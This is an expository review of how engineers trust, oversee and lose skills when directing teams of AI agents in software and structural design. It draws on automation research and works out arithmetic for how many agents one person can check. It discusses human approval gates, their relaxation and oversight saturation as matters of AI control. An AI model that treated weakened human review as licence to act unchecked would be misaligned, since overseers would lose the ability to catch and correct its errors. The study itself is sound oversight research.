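# Trust, oversight and skill erosion when engineers work with teams of AI agents

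## What engineers delegate to teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language-model system that plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a structural-analysis program. In an agent team, several agents divide a task or check each other's work, with one or a few people in charge. AI companies sell coding tools that can run such teams, and researchers have built prototypes that design beams, building frames and storage racks. An engineer who uses an agent team writes less code or does fewer calculations, and instead describes the job, answers the agents' questions and judges their results. This raises three questions: whether engineers trust the agents' work more than it deserves, what it takes to check that work, and what happens to engineers' skills when agents do the work engineers used to learn from.

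Engineers did more of the job themselves with older software, but with agents they become supervisors. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) distinguishes tools such as compilers and autocomplete, which help a person carry out a task, from agents, which accept a goal, work through many steps, call on other tools or agents, and return a result for review.

### A software task, from request to merge

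For a small job, such as making a web shop lock an account after five failed logins, the engineer types the request in a sentence or two. This is the first point where a person shapes the outcome, and it is easy to neglect because a short request leaves a lot open. This one doesn't specify whether the five failures must be in a row or whether the lock expires.

Most agent teams split the work by role. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes two early examples. ChatDev ran design, coding and testing as chats between role-playing agents, and MetaGPT put standard operating procedures into its agents' instructions. In *AgentForge* (2026), a newer research system, the planner receives the request, notes from earlier work and fragments of the existing code. It returns an ordered list of steps, each with a description, the agent that should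 do it and, where needed, the file to change. The coder writes a new file or, if the file exists, only the lines that differ, which costs less and leaves fewer places for errors. The tester then writes tests for the coder's output, covering ordinary use, edge cases and error conditions. Many teams add a reviewer agent that reads the result and sends it back if something looks wrong.

A mistake in the plan can pass through every later step in this chain. If the planner takes "five failed logins" to mean five in total, the coder will build that, and the tester, working from the coder's output, may well confirm it. The tests would pass, and the shop would lock out a customer who had mistyped a password five times in three years. A person who read the plan before any code was written could catch the mistake in seconds.

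In Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, one agent leads a team, and its teammates claim tasks from a shared list and write to each other through a mailbox. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes several ways for an engineer to intervene while the agents work. The engineer can read a teammate's transcript, or message, interrupt or stop the teammate. Permission prompts require approval for single actions, such as an edit or a command. The engineer can also install small scripts that prevent an agent from marking a task complete until, for example, the tests pass. Teammates can draw up a plan before they change anything, but the software approves it automatically, without review by the lead agent. The permission prompts still apply afterwards. The feature is experimental and off by default, but once it is on, a team can form without the engineer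 asking for one.

The finished change goes into a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before it joins the shared code. GitHub, the code-hosting company, requires two human checks at this stage for its own agent, Copilot. First, a person must click a button to start the automated workflows, which build and test the code and may have access to passwords or other secrets. Second, a person must review the change. In *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub asks reviewers to check it as thoroughly as any other contribution. If a project requires approvals, approval from the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, so someone else must approve the change.

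In 2026, GitHub made two human approvals optional. From March, administrators could let the Copilot coding agent's workflows run without approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) cites slow feedback as the reason and acknowledges the security risk. From September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators could also count an AI reviewer's approval towards the required number, for the whole project or for chosen files. This setting is off by default, but a project that requires one approval and turns it on can merge code that no second person has read. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that this should become normal, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. This proposal depends heavily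 on someone correctly identifying the high-risk changes.

### A structural design task, from request to signature

Structural engineers have had good analysis software for decades, but they still worked by hand to turn a client's wishes into numbers, read the building code and reconcile the results of different programs. Agents now take on those steps. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system of five agents, which is a good example because it lets the engineer step in at several points.

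Suppose an engineer asks for a 12-metre beam that rests on a support at each end and carries 25 kilonewtons per metre. The first agent extracts the structure type, span, load and material. Its instructions are not to guess at ambiguous wording and to list any contradictions for the engineer to settle. The engineer then confirms the values.

A second agent builds a finite-element model, which divides the structure into small pieces so that a program can compute forces and movements. Before the computation starts, the engineer also has to confirm a drawing of the model that shows its dimensions, supports and loads. Other systems split the modelling among several agents. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent places the joints and another defines the columns and girders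 between them.

OpenSeesPy, an open-source solver, computes the response instead of the language model, and conventional code compares the result with the limits in the design standard. Luo and colleagues write this as V = Φ(Ψ(θ)), where θ is the design parameters, Ψ the finite-element analysis, Φ the code check and V the list of violations. A beam of this type may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, here 48 millimetres. If the first attempt sags by 58 millimetres, V contains one violation, 21% over the limit, and the system gives the language model that figure and instructs it to use a deeper section or a stronger material. The solver then analyses the new θ. The loop ends when V is empty. If violations remain after ten rounds, the system marks the design as failed and leaves the decision to the engineer.

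A design that passes gets a score for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the score is low, the agents produce three alternatives, run each through the solver, and let the engineer choose. The last two agents make the drawing and write the calculation report. The engineer reads the report, makes the final judgement and remains responsible for the design. Where the law requires a licensed engineer's seal, the engineer who signs takes on a duty that American rules call "responsible charge".

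*Automating Structural Engineering Workflows with Large Language Model Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents another prototype, MASSE, which also delegates the final verdict to an agent. Analyst agents gather loads and code provisions, engineer agents compute capacity and response, and a "Safety Manager" agent declares the structure adequate or inadequate. The test case was warehouse racking. In earthquake-prone places such as British Columbia and California, a structural engineer must certify the loading report for such racks, so the agent's verdict cannot be final there.

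The engineer's confirmation of the drawing matters because Luo and colleagues' automatic checks establish only that the model has joints, at least one fixed support and correctly applied loads. A 10-metre beam passes these checks as easily as a 12-metre one. If the first agent misread the span, the solver will compute an accurate answer for the wrong beam, that beam will pass the code check, and the report will look complete. Looking at the preview is the engineer's best chance to catch the error. How often engineers would catch it is unknown, because a script clicked through every human step in the main experiments.

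*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole chain from interpreted requirements through the model, solver output and code checks to the report. A fluent report can hide an error at any step. In the paper's tests, agents with only generic guidance produced a structural model in 87% of runs but got everything right in 22%. An engineer who sees a model and a tidy report has therefore learned little about whether the work is correct.

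### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

The largest teams already produced far more work than a person could follow. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. People supplied 60 statements to prove, 47 results from an earlier version and the two roles. After that, no researcher steered the work. A classifier, rather than a person answering permission prompts, checked every command and file edit before it ran. The proof had nearly two million lines, a seventh as many as the earlier version's 13 million.

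The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so nobody needs to read them. A person only has to make sure that the theorem at the end is the intended one. Engineers seldom have a check like that. Software tests cover only the cases that a person or an agent thought of, and a structural solver accounts only for what the model of the building contains.

Agents now do some core engineering work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have done and three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch. Coding tools now let several agents work at once in separate copies of the code. According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), the engineer's work shifts from following one agent to managing branches, dependencies, test results and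 merge decisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when each can treat the others as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they work as equals with no hierarchy.

Most research on how people work with agents concerns software. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the AIDev dataset alone contains 932,791 pull requests by agents. The structural systems are prototypes with small test sets. Luo and colleagues used 44 cases, Qin and colleagues used 150 scenarios, and Liang and colleagues used 100 problems. These tests measure what the agents produce and provide little evidence about how engineers behave when supervising them.

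### The basic terms

*Trust* is a person's belief that an agent will do a task properly. A bridge engineer who expects the agent to pick the right wind load trusts it on wind loads. *Reliance* is what the person does with that belief, whether accepting the work, checking it or redoing it. She relies on the agent when she puts its wind load into her model without looking it up. Trust and reliance can differ, since an engineer with a deadline may accept work that she doubts.

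*Over-reliance* means accepting output that a reasonable check would have rejected, as when a developer approves a pull request whose tests never run the new code. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which people stop using an accurate system after seeing it fail once.

One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own knowledge. For example, an engineer might remember that a similar floor needed beams 600 millimetres deep, see 400 in the agent's report, and decide that her memory must be wrong.

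*Calibration* is the match between how far a person trusts an agent and how reliable it is on the task at hand. A developer who skims an agent's changes to the help pages but reads every line of its encryption code is well calibrated if the agent is good at the first and unreliable at the second. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, give three reasons why calibration is harder with agents than with earlier automation. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can inspect them all beforehand. It writes fluently whether or not it has good grounds for what it writes. It also changes when its maker updates the model or when it gains new tools and memory, so what a developer has learned about it from long experience may suddenly be out of date.

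*Oversight* is everything a person does to direct, limit, check and correct agents before, during and after their work. For example, an engineer might bar an agent from the payment code, stop it when it pursues a bad idea, and read the final change.

*Skill loss* is the decline of an ability a person once had, as when a senior engineer who used to size continuous beams by hand can no longer do it after years of delegating the job. *Missed skill formation* is the failure to acquire the ability at all, as when a graduate has only ever seen agents do the job. *Skill erosion* covers both. It shows in *unassisted performance*, which is how well a person does the task without AI, so it can stay hidden as long as the agents work.

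### How trust, oversight and skill depend on each other

How much engineers check an agent's work depends on how much they trust it. *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how Anthropic's own staff review an agent's work by hand at first, then give it more freedom on each type of task after repeated successes. Agents eventually handled 500 bug fixes independently. This approach is sensible, but it works only if the early reviewers could reliably tell success from failure.

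Checking the agents' work takes skill. To see that a preview shows the wrong beam, or that a test confirms the wrong rule, an engineer must have a fair idea of what the right one looks like, and people get that idea largely from doing the work. Liang and colleagues compare the traditional office, where juniors learn through long apprenticeships under senior engineers, with a future one in which a senior engineer oversees junior agents. Their comparison does not cover how people would become senior engineers in the future office.

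Trust, weak oversight and skill erosion can reinforce one another. An engineer who trusts the agents delegates more, practises less and gets worse at checking their work, and then has little choice but to trust them. Ahmed and colleagues describe cascades of this kind, in which delegation erodes people's ability to judge a case independently or to step in when a system fails. They built their model by synthesising research from healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields, and they leave its validation to future studies.

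Teams can delegate work to agents without losing the ability to oversee it. Stronger automatic checks would make oversight depend less on engineers' judgment, and teams can choose to keep some of the work themselves. Some groups at Anthropic cap how much their agents do in a day, partly to keep up with review and partly to retain the skills they care about. Anthropic gives no measurements of whether the cap works.

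## What research on earlier automation predicts

Psychologists and engineers who studied power plants, chemical works and cockpits warned in the 1980s that delegating work to automation could erode the skill needed to supervise it. People discussing AI agents today use many of the same terms. The earlier theories mostly concern operators who keep a running machine within limits, whereas an engineer who directs agents mostly judges finished work. Some of the predictions therefore apply to work with agents better than others.

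### The supervisor's job

In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe a person setting the starting conditions and making occasional adjustments while a computer controls the process from moment to moment. They compare the computer to a knowledgeable staff member.

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who chaired the workshop behind that report, divided the supervisor's work into five stages, summarised in *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026). In *Plan*, the supervisor works out what the machine can do and sets goals, limits and a strategy. In *Teach*, they turn the plan into instructions. In *Monitor*, they watch whether the work is on course, and in *Intervene*, they revise the instructions or take more direct control. In *Learn*, they reflect on what happened and apply the lessons to the next plan. Intervene leads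 back to Teach in a short loop, and through Learn to Plan in a longer one.

The stages fit the example of the web shop that locks an account after five failed logins. The engineer decides that the failures must be consecutive (Plan) and writes this into the request (Teach). She follows the agent's transcript (Monitor), sees that the agent is counting all failures since the account opened, stops it (Intervene) and rewrites the request (Teach again). Afterwards she adds a line on counting failures to the project's standing instructions (Learn). If she had planned carelessly, she would have had more monitoring and repair to do later.

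Sheridan developed his five stages for machines that carried out goals or instructions people had specified. Agents decide more about how to do the work, so Park and colleagues revised the five stages into seven after observing 19 developers.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what goes wrong when people supervise automation. Bainbridge argues that designers may see operators as unreliable and want to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate. Operators keep the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. They generally have to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

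Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a novice. He may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudgement. And he takes over only when something is already wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

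Knowledge fades in the same way. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. They don't retain classroom theory without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Software teams are in a similar position as long as the people checking the agents learned to program without them.

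The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has only been monitoring and must act at once has to decide based on very little information.

Operators also struggle to monitor automation for long periods. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

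The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is hard to see why someone whose judgement was too poor to make the decisions would judge well enough to approve them.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested some hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.

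Her paper draws on separate studies for the steps of its argument. It does not follow any one group of operators from automation to lost skill to a failed intervention.

An engineer's blog post from the consultancy Capgemini applies the argument to coding agents and concludes that better AI makes the problem worse. If agents succeed at 90% of tasks, developers handle the other 10% and stay in practice. If agents succeed at 99.9%, developers handle only one task in a thousand, probably among the hardest.

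Better agents can leave developers worse at catching errors and still improve the overall result. Suppose agents get 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong and well-practised developers catch 90 of the errors, so ten get through. If better agents get only one task wrong and out-of-practice developers miss it, one gets through. The product is then worse only if that one error does more harm than the ten would have.

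Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites the lumberjack effect, psychologist Chris Wickens's term for how automation can improve routine performance but make the outcome more catastrophic when a situation falls outside the routine. A web shop may accept one larger bug in place of ten small ones, but the designer of a bridge or a pressure vessel has much less room for such trades.

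### Misuse, disuse and the grounds for trust

Bainbridge explains why a supervisor may be unable to step in. Whether the supervisor tries to depends on reliance, for which Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms in 1997. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Over-reliance on agents is misuse in this sense. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for how people will then perform, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. An example would be an administrator who lets an AI reviewer's approval replace a person's because people are slow, without asking whether anyone will still understand the code.

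False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because the designer has overlooked how rare the real problem is. Suppose ten in 1,000 code changes contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer agent flags nine of them but also flags a tenth of the sound changes. It raises 108 warnings, of which 99 are false. Developers will soon learn to ignore its warnings, including the nine correct ones.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

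Lee and See explain such cases partly through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude is based on beliefs about the agent. It influences behaviour but does not determine it, because workload and self-confidence also matter. For example, an operator may trust a system but not use it because setting it up takes too long.

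They sort the grounds for trust into three kinds of information:

| Ground | What it tells the person | Example with a structural design agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does, and how reliably | It sized the last 30 beams correctly |
| Process | How it works, and whether the method suits the situation | It uses a solver and the right design standard |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Its maker built it for simple beams, and this is a curved stair |

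Trust that rests on only one of these grounds is fragile. An engineer who knows only that the agent got 30 beams right has little basis for trusting it with a stair. People also infer one ground from another, for instance a sound method from good results, and they can be wrong.

Lee and See want trust to have three properties. *Calibration* is the match between trust and capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A developer who trusts an agent that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether someone trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the system as a whole. Someone who trusts an agent with database migrations because they trust it with unit tests lacks functional specificity. If their trust doesn't change when the agent moves to an unfamiliar codebase, they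 lack temporal specificity.

Lee and See also note that people trust engineers largely because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing the individual. Agents write like engineers, and a reader could easily trust them in the same way, although agents have no licence that could be revoked.

### Complacency and being out of the loop

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treat poor monitoring as a matter of attention, though it can look like laziness or blind faith. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. The person then checks the manual tasks more often and the automated one less often. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice doesn't fix it.

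One experiment that Lee and See describe counts against the idea of a complacent personality. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A manager who wants careful reviewers would therefore learn little from asking who is sceptical of AI. How much else a reviewer is doing at the same time is probably a better guide. If so, an engineer who starts a second agent while the first is running, and answers messages in between, makes her own complacency more likely.

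Besides losing attention, supervisors who have stopped doing a task themselves lose track of its state, which researchers call being *out of the loop*. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the system failed, people took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working out an answer to passively receiving one. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

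This result suggests leaving part of the task with the person. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate arrangements, in which operator and computer share a task, as a way to keep the operator involved. The structural prototype that offers three alternative designs and lets the engineer choose is a small step in this direction, though choosing a design still takes less thought than producing one.

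Endsley derives what she calls the automation conundrum from three decades of such studies. The more a system automates, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. They may not notice this. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people were of a situation and how aware they thought they were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. An engineer's belief that she has kept up with her agents is therefore weak evidence that she has.

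### How far an agent resembles an autopilot

An autopilot performs a narrow task under rules fixed before take-off, whereas a coding agent can choose whether to search the files, rewrite a function, install a library or change the test. Alenezi relates this to a standard model that divides automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Agents automate all four to a high degree, and the model predicts that this combination places the heaviest burden on the supervisor.

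When a task is open-ended, users have less process information on which to base their trust, and a good record is harder to generalise. Thirty good pull requests are weaker evidence about the next one than thirty smooth landings are about the next landing in similar weather, because the next pull request may involve a different method in a different part of the codebase. Endsley adds that machine learning leaves no readable rules, so users have to work out from experience how the system behaves, and they often get it wrong.

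The older systems had no real counterpart to fluent explanation. People usually judge information by its source, its age, and any noise or conflict in it, and Endsley argues that an answer in confident natural language removes these cues. She wrote about the ChatGPT of 2023, and one of her five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, has become less convincing since a team of agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The other four do not depend on weak AI, and in them she predicts more trouble for supervisors as systems become more capable, more adaptive and more natural in conversation.

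Supervisors can also question an agent in prose, which they could never do with an autopilot. A structural engineer can ask which clause of the standard the agent applied and then look it up. The answer helps her because she can check it against a source outside the conversation. If she doesn't check it, a convincing answer shows her only that the agent writes well. Bainbridge raised a related concern that operators may learn little about a plant from well-designed displays, because people remember what they have had to think about and such displays take little effort to read. A clear summary of a code change could have the same drawback.

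Engineers doing design work have a large advantage over pilots because they rarely have to take over from automation within seconds. Bainbridge's hardest cases were processes that nobody can simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, she recommended automatic shutdown, and she noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A pull request or a beam calculation can wait while an engineer works through a problem. When agents operate a live service or a plant, however, engineers may have to take over within seconds.

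Instead, the problem is noticing that anything is wrong. When a process goes out of control, a needle moves or an alarm sounds, but when an agent designs a beam for the wrong span, the report may look clean and nothing may reveal the error until someone loads the floor. Bainbridge's points about monitoring therefore apply to design work better than her points about manual control. For civil, structural and mechanical engineering, this is an inference from theory, since the classic studies observed people who ran plants, ships and aircraft rather than designers.

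The rate of failure also differs. Bainbridge allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. Agents that often make mistakes could keep their supervisors alert and skilled in the same way. But many of an agent's errors trigger no alarm, and an engineer gets practice only from the errors she finds.

### When Bainbridge's argument fails

The argument holds only if a person will sometimes have to step in when the automation fails, and if supervising the automation does not maintain the skills needed to do so.

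Some automation practically never needs rescue by its users. Most programmers cannot read the machine code that their compilers produce, and this does little harm, because compilers seldom err and specialists repair them when they do. Lean checks mathematical proofs with similar reliability. Agents are this dependable only where a similarly reliable check covers their work. The Capgemini post correctly objects that perfect reliability is impossible because new situations always arise, but users can do without the skill even when automation is imperfect, if failures do little harm, software detects and reverses them, or a small group keeps the skill on everyone's behalf.

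The other premise is more open to dispute. Supervising a chemical plant meant watching dials, which didn't teach operators to control the plant. Supervising a coding agent means reading code, looking for faults and deciding what the program should do, which are all part of a programmer's skill. The Capgemini post, though pessimistic, proposes making review of agents' output the new entry point for junior developers. A senior and a junior would direct agents side by side, probe the results and discuss when to overrule the agents. The author expects juniors to develop a critical eye and see a wider range of technology than they used to.

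Bainbridge would probably have asked what feedback the junior gets. She held that people develop useful knowledge by using it and learning whether it worked, and that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. An engineer reviewing an agent's work can practise the judgement she will need when the agent is wrong by estimating a beam's depth before she opens the report and then accounting for the difference. She gets no such practice if she just opens the report and finds it reasonable. The post offers no measurements of either kind of review, and it presents its proposal for short practice exercises as a hypothesis.

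### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Even when a skill fades, the loss may not matter. Few structural engineers still analyse frames by moment distribution, the hand method that computers displaced, and few clients would pay them to. Practice also takes hours that an engineer could spend on something else. Alenezi argues similarly that, as professional work moves towards specifying, reviewing and directing agents, courses that train students to produce work unassisted prepare them for a shrinking part of the job.

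Bainbridge's argument does not contradict this, because it only supports keeping the skills that people need to monitor and intervene. By that standard, a programmer can forget the exact syntax of a library call, because the computer will reject a wrong one. But she still needs to be able to see that a program locks out the wrong customers, because that error might otherwise go unnoticed. Alenezi similarly wants to preserve foundational understanding, on the grounds that supervision without comprehension is empty.

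Skills are hard to separate. Sizing beams by hand is slow, and a solver does it better. But an engineer who has done it a few hundred times also knows, without calculating, that 400 millimetres is too shallow for a certain floor, and she needs that knowledge to question an agent's report. A firm that drops the exercise as obsolete may lose that judgement too, and may not notice for years because its senior engineers still have the judgement they acquired long ago.

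## The arithmetic of checking many agents

Even an engineer with excellent judgement has limited time to check agents' work. Researchers who studied people in charge of several robots worked out how many one person can supervise. Simple probability shows how much a second check adds and what it means when two checkers agree. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless a named study measured them.

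### How many agents one person can supervise

A supervised robot alternates between two states. For a while it has the person's attention (the *interaction time*, IT), and then it works acceptably by itself (the *neglect time*, NT). Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up as IT/(IT + NT). The inverse of this share is the *fan-out* (FO), the number of robots that one person can run at once:

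FO = (IT + NT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent works unattended for 45 minutes, and the engineer then needs 15 minutes to check the result and set the next task. Each agent takes up a quarter of her time, so she can run four. If a faster model finishes the same work in 15 minutes and checking still takes 15, each agent takes up half her time and she can run only two. Her output stays the same, because she checks four tasks an hour either way.

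In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots that searched a maze. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the average number that a person kept active fell from 2.54 to 0.89. In another test, people kept 1.46 of the simplest robots active, but 5.11 of those that could plan a way around obstacles. An agent therefore saves a person's attention by taking on a longer stretch of work, as long as the instructions don't take much longer to write.

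The formula also allows more agents when an engineer rushes her checks, because it doesn't count the errors she misses. If she skims each result in five minutes, the formula gives ten agents (45/5 + 1).

In practice, people manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. Olsen and Wood at first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. This overestimated neglect time, because users stepped in sooner when they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An agent that could work alone for 45 minutes gives a fan-out of only 2.3 if its engineer checks it after 20 minutes and spends 15 minutes on each check.

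Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle waits when the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Waits for a busy operator averaged 35 seconds, and waits because the operator hadn't noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. Including both kinds of wait cut the estimated fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the main cause of delay was the loss of awareness that Endsley describes.

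Switching between tasks takes time too. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, and Olsen and Wood count it as part of interaction time. If the engineer in the example needs five minutes to recall what each agent was doing, her interaction time rises to 20 minutes and her fan-out falls from 4 to 3.25. If each agent also waits ten minutes for her, her fan-out falls to 2.5.

The last figure is probably too strict for ordinary software work. Waiting can put a drone in danger but only delays a finished pull request, so a team that tolerates delay can run more agents. However, four agents would leave the engineer no slack. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which in this example means about 2.8 agents. Better tools may help. Developers who tried the monitoring tool in *ParallelPilot*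 (2026) expected to supervise 1.44 more agents comfortably, though nobody tested whether they could.

Agents can also interrupt with questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that need the same person at once. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. An agent could search old records instead, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records hold the answer, and a 50% chance that any one search finds it if they do, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance drops to 17% for the second search if the first fails, and to 10% for the third if both fail.

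Wang and colleagues prove that any rule that scores each task separately will sometimes pick the wrong question to answer first, because the best choice depends on the other tasks in the queue. An agent with other work left can do better by asking early, since the person can reply while the agent keeps working. In 864 simulated sets of tasks, a policy that compared tasks in pairs had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules. They assume that the person's answers are always right.

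### When reviews queue up

Fan-out describes one engineer with her own agents. Where a whole team's agents send changes to the same few reviewers, a queue forms, and Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model it with a standard formula for the average wait:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewers are busy, s is the average time a task takes and c² measures how much that time varies. With 15-minute reviews and c² = 1, a change waits 15 minutes if the reviewers are busy half the time, 45 minutes at 75% and 135 minutes at 90%. The formula assumes that changes keep arriving at random however long the queue gets. This assumption fits a shared stream of pull requests better than one engineer's four agents, which stop producing changes while they wait for her.

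Agents affect both s and c². Most of their changes need only a quick look, but a few pass review and need long repairs later, so waits can grow even while the average time per task falls. The repairs also add to the human time that agents require. If a review takes 15 minutes and one change in 20 later needs five hours of repair, the average change takes 30 minutes of human time, so agents save no time on a task that an engineer could do herself in half an hour.

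Bartolucci and Vivo also show that reviewers with a long queue have good reason to check less, because every minute on one change delays all the others. Their result is theoretical, but patent examiners face the same pressure in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that when promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and these patents are less often valid. The paper also gives a condition for proper review, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time each needs and C the time available. A reviewer with six hours a day can give 24 changes 15 minutes each. If agents produce 40, either 16 wait or each gets nine minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure reveals it.

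### What a second check adds

One response is to let an agent review the changes first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes each have one defect, and an agent reviewer catches 80% of the defects without raising any false alarms. It sends 16 changes back, which leaves 984 changes, four of them defective. If the engineer catches half of these four, two get through. Reviewing alone at the same rate, she would have let ten through.

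This calculation assumes that the defects the agent missed are no harder for her to find than the others, but they may well be harder. When she works alone, she might catch half of all defects, but mostly the obvious ones that the agent catches too. If she finds only one of the four defects the agent missed, three get through.

Her review takes much more time per defect found once the agent has checked the changes. At 15 minutes per change, she spends 250 hours reviewing all 1,000 changes and finds ten defects, or one every 25 hours. After the agent's check, she spends 246 hours and finds only one or two. For a web shop this is probably a poor use of an engineer's time, but it may be worthwhile if the remaining defect is an undersized beam.

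The second check is worth more when the engineer uses information the agent didn't have. If both agents worked from the same misread span, measuring it on the architect's drawing will help her more than reading the calculations a third time.

### Looking for rare defects

The agent reviewer also makes defects rarer in the changes the engineer sees, from 20 in 1,000 to about four in 1,000 in the example. Breast screening in North America has a similar rate, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

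People tend to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory searches in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

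People miss rare targets partly because they come to expect none and demand more evidence before they report one. They may also stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did not remove it, including showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, filming them and making them wait before they answered. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether having two people search helps.

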